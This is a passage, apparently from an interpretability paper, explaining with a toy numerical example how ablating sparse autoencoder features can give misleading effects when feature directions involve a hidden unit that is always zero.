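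SAE features seem less exposed to this problem than directions trained to change the output. An SAE is trained to reconstruct natural hidden states, which does little to favor directions that include a unit that is always zero. The exception is when features' contributions to such a unit cancel. In the toy network at x = 4, the hidden units are (4, 0, 4). Suppose a dictionary reconstructs them from two features with directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), each with an activation of 2. Ablating the first leaves (2, −2, 2) and lowers the output from 4 to −2. Ablating the second leaves (2, 2, 2) and raises the output to 6. The first feature appears to promote the output and the second to suppress it, but both results depend on a hidden unit that is always zero in normal use. Ablating both features together gives an output of 0, the same as ablating a single feature that points along (1, 0, 1).
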